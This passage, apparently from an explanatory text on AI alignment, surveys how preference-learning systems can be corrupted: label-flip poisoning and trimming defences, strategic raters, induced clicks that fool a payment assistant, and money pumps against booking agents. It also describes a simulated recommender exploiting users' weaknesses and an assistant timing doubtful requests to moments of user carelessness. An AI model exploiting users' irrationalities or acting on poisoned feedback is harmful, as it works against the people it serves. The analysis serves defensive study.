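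Suppose that, of 1,000 comparisons, ten have an effect of 2 and the rest have an effect of 0.2. Without a defence, ten flips could shift the average pull by up to 10 × 2 / 1,000, or 0.02. If the developer discards the top ten, ten flips can shift it by at most 10 × 0.2 / 990, or about 0.002.

However, the discarded comparisons may have been honest, and they were among the most informative. The paper's general formula limits the error from discarding them to 0.022 in this example. Adding the two errors gives a guarantee of 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.02 without a defence. The true error may be much smaller than the guarantee, but the case for trimming has to rest on experiments.

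Yang and colleagues ran those experiments on three public preference datasets. Trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons, while the softer version gave a smoother trade-off between resisting attacks and keeping information. Trimming can achieve very little if every comparison has a similar effect. Most of the theory assumes fixed features, which a large language model doesn't have. The tests on more complex models were small and preliminary.

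### The rater who exaggerates

An adversary who flips labels corrupts other people's judgements to damage the system or turn it to her own purpose. A *strategic rater* is a legitimate participant who exaggerates her real preference about how the system should behave to get more of what she wants. Looking for bad labels is less likely to catch a strategic rater, because her reports may be in the same direction as her real preference.

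Suppose a developer asks five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how readily an assistant should pay refunds without checking. Their honest answers are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and the developer uses the mean, which is 5. If one of the people who wants 6 says 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.8, close to the 6 she wants. The two who want 4 can respond by saying 0, and soon the developer can learn very little from the ratings about what anybody thinks.

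The median, the middle of the five answers when sorted, stays at 5 whether she says 6 or 10. If she said anything below 5, the median would fall, which she doesn't want, so she can't do better than answer honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when there is a single scale and everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number. But the definition only covers people acting alone, and three of the five could still control the median by agreeing on an answer.

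### What it costs to remove the incentive

Raters judge a language model's answers on many qualities at once, which makes the problem harder. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues assume that each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer wants the highest average value across raters. They show that two existing methods for learning from raters with different tastes aren't strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

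One of their examples has two raters and two answers. To make it concrete, suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Answer A scores ½ for each quality, while answer B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for politeness. The table shows what happens if the first rater falsely claims to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity:

| | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | System picks | True value to rater 1 | True value to rater 2 |
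|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | ¾ | A | ½ | ½ |
| Rater 1 lies | ½ | ¾ | B | ¾ | 0 |

The lie leaves the rater who tells it ¼ better off and the other rater ½ worse off. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can wipe out nearly all the value one of these methods could have achieved. She does this by overstating her view on a feature that nobody, including her, really cares about.

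A developer can remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences by using a strategyproof method, but with *k* raters, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value in the worst case. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter goes badly if everyone else disagrees with her, and the two options may both be poor. Raters who mostly agree, however, would lose little even if the system followed just one of them.

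The proposed remedy again uses the median. The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible weights. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. As the number of raters also grows, the policy approaches the best one.

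This escapes the 1/*k* limit only because it assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. That is doubtful for text, where more thorough answers are usually longer. The developer also has to track who gave each label, whereas ordinary training pools labels anonymously.

### When raters can only misstate a direction

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) offers a more encouraging result. It considers a system that settles each of many separate choices between two answers by a vote. The vote counts only which answer each rater prefers, not by how much, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to choose it. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that a rater can't gain by misreporting her preference. She can't exaggerate because she reports only which answer she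 prefers, and reporting the wrong one can only help the answer she likes less.

They also show that ordinary pooled training becomes such a rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model infers the strength of a rater's preference from how often she chooses her favourite answer. A rater with a mild preference might choose it 60% of the time. She can exaggerate by choosing it every time, which makes her preference look far stronger than it is. A rater who would honestly choose it every time cannot make her preference look any stronger.

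Kleine Buening and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion because they assume raters can manipulate these frequencies. Real raters are inconsistent, either because they care little or because their honest feedback is erratic, so ordinary training is at best approximately strategyproof. The newer result also assumes that values depend on fixed features and that the choices in training are representative of those the system will face in use.

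A rule that counts only which answer each rater prefers ignores how strongly they prefer it. If nine people slightly prefer one answer and the tenth would be badly hurt by it, the tenth person's vote counts no more than any other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a simple version of the rule, in which a randomly chosen rater decides, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. They then tested it on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems. Such extreme disagreements didn't arise in these tests, and the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best total.

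### Whose intent the system serves

Even if every rater is honest, somebody has to decide how to combine their views. An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on pooled preferences amounts to a voting rule, even when the designers mean to stay neutral. The most notable such rule is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

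Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with each first place worth 2 points and each second place worth 1. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. That may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last. But if two of the three raters who favour A falsely rank B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

Those two raters moved the system closer to what most of the group wanted. Whether they widened or narrowed the gap between intent and action depends on whose intent counts. They defeated the developer's intent if the system is supposed to follow it and she wanted a broadly acceptable answer, but they helped the system if it is supposed to serve the majority. The person who later uses the assistant may not have been one of the raters, and she may want something different from all of them.

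The developer's choice of raters and voting rule therefore determines much of the outcome even without an adversary, and it can leave some people badly served. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 people's preferences about language-model answers to compare ordinary pooled training, their strategyproof rule and a rule that maximises total value. Under all three, some people did worse than if the system had picked between answers at random. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing every rater a minimum result, but the average result falls as the minimum rises. The guarantee also gives raters a new reason to exaggerate, because each rater's protection depends on how much harm they report.

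## What human behaviour reveals when it is not goal-directed

A rater who compares two answers is trying to state a judgement. AI systems can also learn from what people do during ordinary work, and some of that expresses no judgement. Suppose the email assistant shows each refund claim with two buttons, "Pay" and "Hold", and learns from the user's clicks how she wants it to treat claims. One morning she means to click "Hold" but clicks "Pay" by mistake. She approves the next ten claims without reading them, as she has every morning for a year. She has never opened the settings page, where automatic payment of small claims is on by default. When the assistant asks about a late claim as she runs for a train, she types "yes, fine".

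The slip, the habit, the untouched default and the hurried reply are all *non-agentic behaviour*, human acts that don't express a goal. The boundary is blurry, because her habit does serve the general goal of saving time. But her approval of the seventh claim isn't evidence of what she thinks of it. A system that treats every act as a choice would infer from that morning that she likes paying claims.

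Designers of recommendation software have run into this problem. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe a field experiment that found "negative engagement", clicks people made because they couldn't find what they were looking for. Software that maximised clicks would keep making it hard for those people to find what they wanted.

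Some acts reveal much less than others about what people want. Suppose automatic payment is on by default. Everyone who wants it leaves it on, and so do 90% of those who don't, because they never look at the setting. A user who wants it is then only 1.1 times as likely to leave it on as one who doesn't, so leaving it on is very weak evidence of wanting it, while switching it off would be strong evidence of not wanting it. Because most users keep the default, whoever sets it also determines what those users appear to have chosen.

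### Running a model of behaviour backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with given wants would act (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). The system uses this model to work out what a person wants from how they act.

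The simplest behavioural model assumes that people always act optimally, which leaves no room for slips. The *Boltzmann model* allows some. It makes the chance of an act rise exponentially with the act's value, so with two options A and B, worth *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> to the person,

*P*(A) = exp(β*V*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(β*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(β*V*<sub>B</sub>))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each score multiplied by β, the *rationality constant*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach perfect rationality.

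In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss from them grows. With a β of 5, a person picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative about once in 150 choices, and an option worth 2 less about once in 22,000. But a finger is just as likely to slip onto the wrong button when the claim is large. The model therefore overstates what a slip reveals about the person's preferences, and does so most when the stakes are highest.

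### The unidentifiability theorem

The obvious improvement is to let the system learn from data how people err, as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't supply both. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns her wants into a *policy* π, meaning what she does in every situation. All her skill, biases and slips belong to the planner. The system sees π and looks for a pair that fits:

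*p*(*R*) = π

They assume that the system already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help it. Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three absurd accounts of the email user always fit:

| What she wants | How she plans | What her slip was |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She acts the same way whatever she wants | Neither a success nor a mistake |
| Exactly what she does, at every step | Perfectly | What she wanted |
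| The opposite of what she does, at every step | She gets everything wrong | One more failure |

A sensible account, in which she wants to pay honest claims and sometimes slips, predicts the same behaviour as these three. Scientists who face several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argued that this preference doesn't help here:

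1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can produce the policy by applying *p* to *R*. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer can build each absurd account from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else". The absurd accounts are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
3. A sensible account also has to specify which acts were mistakes and how bad each one was. That is extra information, so the sensible account is probably longer.

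The third step is a conjecture. The evidence given for it is that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.

A related result doesn't need the conjecture. Suppose we reverse the sign of both parts of the sensible account, so that the user wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in a way that defeats those reversed wants. This account predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short, which seems fair for any ordinary language.

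People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so the theorem doesn't make wants unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. They think a full list of these assumptions would be far too long to write by hand.

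### How good the assumptions have to be

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested what happens when a system's assumptions about people are wrong. They simulated people with known wants and biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness, because researchers have no independent record of what real people want. When the system treated a biased person's errors as random, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. But with the right model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whatever speed she prefers, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals her preference. A system that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random errors.

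These results are encouraging, but they don't show how large an error in the model a system can tolerate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when people choose on a continuous scale, an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the assumed model can lead the system to infer a badly wrong reward function. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the acts the system records, which they consider unlikely to happen naturally. But they also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The condition rules out, for example, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla and switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better. In their experiments, including one with real people's play in a simple computer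 game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward.

This reassurance depends on nobody causing the errors deliberately. An adversary who knows which acts a system learns from has good reason to disturb those acts. She couldn't match the precision of the mathematical construction, but she only needs an error she can profit from, not the largest possible one.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They show that if the system's assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait, is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. This is because a reward function can include a bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it. At the assumed rate the two cancel, so they don't affect behaviour and the system can't detect them. At a slightly different rate they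 don't fully cancel, and if the bonus is large enough, the remainder outweighs everything the person cares about.

Skalse and Abate's results describe what a system can guarantee across all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues' experiments cover a few ordinary tasks, so both can be right. The guarantee matters more for security. The choice of model also matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that assuming optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates several forms, including a wrong value of β. However, β still determines how far a single act moves the system's belief.

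People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the system can assume only that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as she does by treating her last choice as what she wants. But no method can guarantee to learn how much she values the other options. If she follows the Boltzmann model and her estimates settle on her true values, the system can recover those values from how often she picks each option. Both guarantees assume that the choices are her own, and a system that copies her last choice would also copy one that an adversary had caused.

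An assistant built on a language model may use no explicit formula for human behaviour, but it still has to predict what people will do and why. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with a large set of real human decisions. It found that the predictions reflected people's expectation that others will act rationally, rather than how people really act. An assistant with this bias would tend to assume that a person had a reason for what was really a slip. These models are now old, and newer ones may predict behaviour more accurately.

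Modelling errors explicitly may not be enough either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing strategic games, using a formula that combines preferences with departures from them. The researchers told each model what to value, so they had a record of its intended preferences, which nobody has for people. Preferences measured with targeted questions didn't consistently explain how the models played. This is only indirect evidence about humans, but it is a reason not to assume that preferences measured in one setting apply in another.

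### Random slips and induced slips

The refund buttons show how much an adversary can gain from a single act. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability to "she wants this sender's claims paid without a check" and 99% to "she wants them held". The option she wants is worth 1 more to her than the other, and β is 5. She clicks "Pay" once.

Imagine 10,000 users in this position. Under the Boltzmann model, 99 of the 100 who want to pay click "Pay", and so do about 66 of the 9,900 who want to hold. Of the roughly 165 who clicked "Pay", 99 meant it, so the system's belief jumps from 1% to 60%. In terms of odds, the click multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148:

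(1/99) × 148 ≈ 1.5

If the system assumes that 10% of clicks land on either button at random, about 94 of the users who want to pay and 555 of those who want to hold click "Pay". Its belief that a user who clicks "Pay" wants to pay then rises only to 14.5%. However high β is, a single click can no longer raise that belief above about 16%, so allowing for accidental clicks removes most of the false confidence.

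Random slips also average out. If the user clicks "Pay" a second and third time, and her slips are independent, the belief rises to 74% and then to 98%. A system that waits for three clicks is therefore fairly safe from accidents.

Suppose the sender can cause the slip, perhaps by timing her claim to arrive in the middle of a routine batch. If she can make users click "Pay" regardless of what they want, those who want to hold the payment will click it as often as those who want to pay. The click then carries no information, so the belief should stay at 1%. But a system that models only random slips would still raise its belief to 14.5% after one induced click and 98% after three.

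Usually the system can't be sure whether somebody induced the clicks. The table shows what it should believe for different chances of that, if an adversary who is at work causes every click:

| Chance that an adversary is at work | Belief after one click | Belief after three clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even a 10% chance of an adversary removes most of the value of repeated clicks. No number of clicks can then raise the belief above about 9%, because one adversary could have produced them all. A designer can therefore model random noise with an error rate, but needs a threat model for noise that someone chooses.

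A system that learns what people want from their behaviour can also cause that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from the sales that they like the products. The purchases alone can't settle whether people really do want the product whenever they see the advert, or whether their wants never changed and the advert overrode them.

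Under one proposed definition, a system overrides someone's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those wants badly. The definition captures induced slips well, but it is hard to apply because a system has to identify what she wants before it can detect that something has overridden those wants. It also has no neutral starting point, so a system that merely fails to help an irrational person counts as overriding her wants.

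### When knowing the user's mistakes becomes dangerous

A system that models human error well also learns when people are easy to exploit. If the assistant knows that before nine o'clock the user approves claims without reading them, it can give those approvals less weight, or it can save its doubtful requests for that time. Gorman and Armstrong argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only a person's values has to offer them something worthwhile to get their cooperation, but if it knows only their irrationalities, all it can do with that knowledge is exploit it.

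They illustrated this with a simulated recommendation system that chooses one of 1,000 videos a day and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that relate to preferences, such as genre, and five that play on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes it is

exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub><sup>2</sup> − Δ<sub>p</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where Δ<sub>R</sub> measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> how far it is from her weaknesses. Only the match with her preferences gives her any benefit, and a score of zero means she would have done equally well with some other activity.

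A system that had information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off, with an average score of −2.4. When a system always chose the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only about 46% and scored about +3. A system that started with information about preferences alone did the least harm at first but became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses, while one that started with weaknesses alone was most harmful at the start and improved as it learned what users liked.

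The exact figures mean little, because the researchers chose the formulas. Most of the harm also comes from the system's goal, since its points depend on finished videos and the formula makes a trick as effective as a good match. Knowledge of irrationalities does harm when somebody with a different goal can use it, as an adversary easily could. A thief who stole the assistant's records of when the user clicks without reading would know when to send a false claim.

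Gorman and Armstrong recommend that AI systems learn values directly, rather than first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Chan and colleagues, in which modelling the bias makes behaviour informative. A designer could compromise by giving the assistant general error rates for people who use such software, without letting it build a profile of an individual user's weak moments. This would lose some accuracy but leave less for an adversary to steal.

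### Acting on doubtful evidence

In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that a system keep its uncertainty about what people want instead of settling on one best guess. For the refund buttons, this means keeping the 14.5% probability in later calculations, so that new evidence can still correct it. Dragan says that uncertainty helps with accidental patterns in the data but not with systematically biased feedback. Induced slips are systematically biased, so a system with the wrong model of slips can be 98% confident and still wrong.

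Uncertainty is useful only if it affects what the system does. With the refund payoffs used earlier, the assistant should pay without asking only if it is more than 99.5% sure. Even three honest clicks don't make it that sure, so it should ask. Dragan also argues that developers should give AI systems an incentive to request oversight for consequential decisions. Asking matters most when nobody can undo the action. If the company can recall a payment within a day, a mistaken click costs it much less money, so skipping the question is less risky.

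A user's answer to a question may not be goal-directed either, as when she says "yes, fine" on her way to the train. The assistant learns more if it asks when she isn't rushed and in a form she can't answer out of habit, such as by having her type the amount. An adversary may also try to shape the question or the answer, but must then influence something the user is thinking about.

The remaining defence is to discount acts that somebody else could have induced. The assistant would record what came just before each act. It would give little weight to a click on "Pay" straight after a message from the claimant, and much more to a change the user made to her settings unprompted. The case for this defence rests on arithmetic like that in the table, since Chan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues studied errors that no outside attacker caused. The drawback is that if a user really does want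 fast payment, the assistant would ignore her clicks until she said so explicitly.

The assistant needn't discount every act equally. If it wrongly believes that the user wants to hold a claim, an honest claimant has to wait, but if it wrongly believes that she wants to pay, the money may be lost. It can therefore require little evidence before accepting an act that narrows its authority, and much more before accepting one that widens it. This suits a company worried about fraud, but it would help an adversary who wanted to delay someone else's refund.

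## Inconsistent preferences and the money pump

A user can have inconsistent preferences even if she never clicks the wrong button. Suppose she has booked a room for a conference and compares three hotels. She prefers A to B because it is cheaper and closer to the venue, B to C because it is cheaper and more comfortable, and C to A because it is closer and more comfortable. Each preference is sensible on its own, since the hotel she prefers is better on two of the three things she cares about.

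Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are *cyclic* if they form a loop, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle differs from a change of mind, because someone who prefers A on Monday and C on Tuesday doesn't contradict herself on either day. In a *preference reversal*, a person picks one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Reversals come from asking in two different ways, by choice and by price, while a cycle can appear even when every question takes the same form.

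### Three swaps and back to the start

Suppose a dealer holds rooms in all three hotels, and the user would pay $1 to move to a hotel she prefers. She starts with A and pays $1 to swap it for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. She is now back in her original room and $3 poorer, and the dealer can start again. This is called a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of standard decision theory, a dean takes three $20 bribes this way from a professor choosing between job contracts.

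A person would probably get suspicious on the second lap. But suppose her assistant handles the booking. It has learned all three preferences correctly, and it may spend up to $1 on any switch she would like. It accepts every offer because each one matches something she has said she wants. At one lap a minute, it would spend $1,440 in eight hours.

The sequence of swaps departs from her intent even though each swap matches it, because if asked, she would have said she didn't want to pay to end up where she started. Learning her preferences more accurately wouldn't help, because the assistant is already right about every pair. The dealer only needs to know about the cycle, which he can discover by making offers and watching which ones the assistant accepts. He doesn't have to lie, forge a record or plant an instruction.

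### Whether being exploitable shows irrationality

Philosophers use the money pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* runs roughly as follows:

1. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and these preferences stay fixed while she trades.
2. If she prefers one option to another, she would pay some amount, however small, to get it.
3. She knows all the offers in advance. Losing to someone who knows more than she does needn't be a sign of irrationality.
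4. At each point, she chooses only by comparing the outcomes she can still reach.
5. In some possible series of offers, she therefore pays for something she could have kept for free.
6. Preferences that lead to this are irrational.

The usual objection is that a person who foresees the pump will stop trading. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the last swap, from B back to A, costs anything. She works backwards. If she reaches the last offer, she will take it, since she prefers A minus $1 to B. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A minus $1, and she prefers C to that, so she will refuse it. The first offer is then a choice between A and C. She takes C and stops, and the dealer gets nothing.

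Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, replied with a dealer who has three chances to trade and repeats any offer the agent refuses. If she refuses to swap A for C at first, she will accept the second time, then swap C for B, and finish with B. If she accepts at once, she can foresee finishing with A minus $1. She prefers that to B, so she makes all three swaps even though she foresees the loss.

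To work out what would follow a refusal, she has to assume that she would keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice, which is doubtful. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this assumption by putting the payment first. The dealer first offers to let her keep A for $1. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

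She would take C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. At the middle step she would take B, because refusing it would leave her with C. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with B. She would rather have A minus $1, so she pays to keep her own room. If a one-cent difference never outweighs her preferences between the hotels, a longer series of such trades can make her pay more than a million dollars in the first one.

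Defenders of cyclic preferences also reply that paying at the start is the best the agent can do, since she can't control what she will choose later. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this but faults her preferences, which are the reason she can't trust her later choices. She might also say that "A after paying needlessly" is a different and worse outcome than "A minus $1", so she would refuse to pay. The book answers that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would ever count as irrational.

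The fourth premise is more open to dispute. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects to the idea of an agent that ignores its past. A person who remembers that she once had A for free could refuse to buy it back. Philosophers use the term *resolute choice* for sticking to a plan even when one later prefers to do otherwise. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this as a defence of cyclic preferences. Whether or not resolute choice is a good theory of human rationality, a developer can build it into software as a fixed rule.

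The dealer doesn't need most of these premises. He doesn't have to reveal his offers in advance, and the assistant may judge each trade as if it were the last. Philosophers find the simple pump unconvincing because foresight defeats it, but it is the one a real assistant is most likely to encounter.

### Preference reversals in people

Gambling experiments provide clear evidence of inconsistent preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one.

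Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Carelessness alone probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The pattern also appeared in a smaller experiment in which 14 students played for real money.

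Economists suspected that low stakes caused preference reversals. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews their experiments, including one that Grether and Plott designed to discredit the finding. Among choices of the safer bet, 56% conflicted with the prices people gave the bets when they received a fixed payment, and 70% did when money was at stake. Braga points out that this comparison makes the effect of incentives look worse than it was, because fewer people chose the safer bet when money was at stake. As a share of all choices, reversals fell slightly, from 29.0% to 26.4%.

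Most preference reversals don't involve cyclic choices. Braga describes a test by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which people chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money set between their prices for the two bets. Of the 620 reversals this method could classify, only 10% involved cyclic choices. In 65.5%, people had overpriced the riskier bet, meaning they priced it above the fixed sum but then chose the sum over the bet. An assistant that looks only for cyclic choices would therefore miss most of these inconsistencies.

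A dealer can exploit inconsistent preferences. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student preferred a safe bet to a risky one but valued the safe bet at 400 points and the risky one at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through buying the risky bet for 550, swapping it for the safe one, and selling that back for 401. He agreed to every step and lost 149 points. He saw the problem as it happened, but he couldn't say which of his answers was wrong. He said lowering his price for the risky bet would only "make myself look rational", and he still wanted to play the safe one.

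### What people learn from losing money

Some experimenters pumped their subjects for real. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985), people chose between bets and priced them in two identical runs. According to Braga, they knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but nobody told them about the pump. After each run, the experimenter took one group through a losing round of trades for every reversal:

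| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is the amount a dealer can take in one round. It fell by about $1.40 without the money pump and $1.50 with it, so practice alone may account for much of the drop. The number of reversals fell much more in the group that lost money to the pump than in the group that didn't.

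Braga reports that Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump on each person, repeating the same pair of bets until the answers became consistent. On the first pair, 29 of 83 people reversed their preferences, and they needed an average of 1.7 losing rounds to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

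The lesson people learn from being pumped can carry over to other decisions. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite one study where it carried over to imaginary choices about seeing wildlife, and another where hypothetical examples of pumping taught it without any real loss. But they doubt that people learn the same lesson in ordinary markets, because transparent pumping is rare outside confidence tricks. In their own experiment, preference reversals didn't become rarer when people traded repeatedly without being pumped.

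Loomes and colleagues suggest that people avoid confidence tricks mainly through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than consistent preferences. An assistant that trades for its user can remove this protection, because it may consider every offer that arrives. The user also doesn't see the small losses that would have taught her to stop.

Researchers still disagree on whether people have stable preferences behind their inconsistent answers. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier data and concluded that, when incentives reward truthful answers, a model of stable preferences plus error fits the data as well as any model could. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest instead that how a question is asked helps shape the answer. A designer has to take a side, at least implicitly, because correcting a user's errors makes sense only if the user has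 a real preference to recover.

Serious purchases may also produce fewer reversals than quick laboratory bets. Braga describes an experiment in which 26 students who wanted a used car chose between two cars and bid on both. None bid more for the car they had rejected, though four bid the same for both. However, they had five days to think about a single pair, which would make a contradiction easier to notice. Braga also doubts that the cars were a fair equivalent of the laboratory bets.

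### Inconsistencies in the agent itself

An agent may have inconsistent preferences even if its user's are consistent. Suppose a booking agent treats whichever room appears first in a list as if it were $2 cheaper. It holds a room in hotel A, and a room in hotel B is equally good. A dealer lists B first and charges $1 to switch, so the agent switches. He then lists A first and charges another $1 to switch back. This pump needs only two options. The developer can prevent it by having the agent compare the rooms in both orders and trade only if it prefers the same room both times. This assumes that the order is unrelated to what the user wants.

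Language models can also be inconsistent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found a mismatch between their measured preferences and their play in strategic games. This mismatch resembles a preference reversal, but it doesn't show that anyone could make money from it.

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could keep a stable flaw in its decision-making that rarely matters in normal use but that an adversary can trigger. The paper is theoretical and tests no real agents. The defeats of the Go program KataGo give the idea some support, though KataGo's weakness was in reading the board rather than in its decision principles.

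One of Casper's examples is a money pump that requires no cyclic preferences. A predictor with access to the agent's code works out which of two boxes the agent will pick. It puts a loss of $1 in that box and a gain of $3 in the other. The agent follows *causal decision theory*, which judges an act only by what the act causes, so it treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the loss is in the left box, the two boxes seem to be worth

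left: 3 − 4*p*

right: 4*p* − 1

The values the agent assigns to the two boxes always add up to $2, so at least one box seems worth $1 or more. The agent plays, loses $1, and by the same reasoning plays again. An adversary could act as the predictor if she had a copy of the same model and its choices were repeatable. An agent that chose by tossing a coin she couldn't predict would gain an average of $1 a round.

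A consistent agent can also lose money if it misjudges risk in a predictable way. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one action is worth 2.5 on average and another 2.3. A person with common biases about money and probability values them at about 1.86 and 2.07, so tends to pick the worse one. The paper uses this kind of model to plan police patrols that make crime less rewarding than offenders expect. A dealer could use the same method against an assistant that has faithfully learned its user's biases.

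### Defences against serial exploitation

An assistant can check what it has learned about a user's preferences for cycles by recording each preference as an arrow from the better option to the worse one and looking for loops. A loop shows that the preferences conflict but not which one is wrong, so the check assumes very little about what the user really wants. It does assume that she held all the preferences during the same period, since old and new ones can form a loop when she has only changed her mind. Preference reversals need a separate check that compares her choices with the prices she puts on the options.

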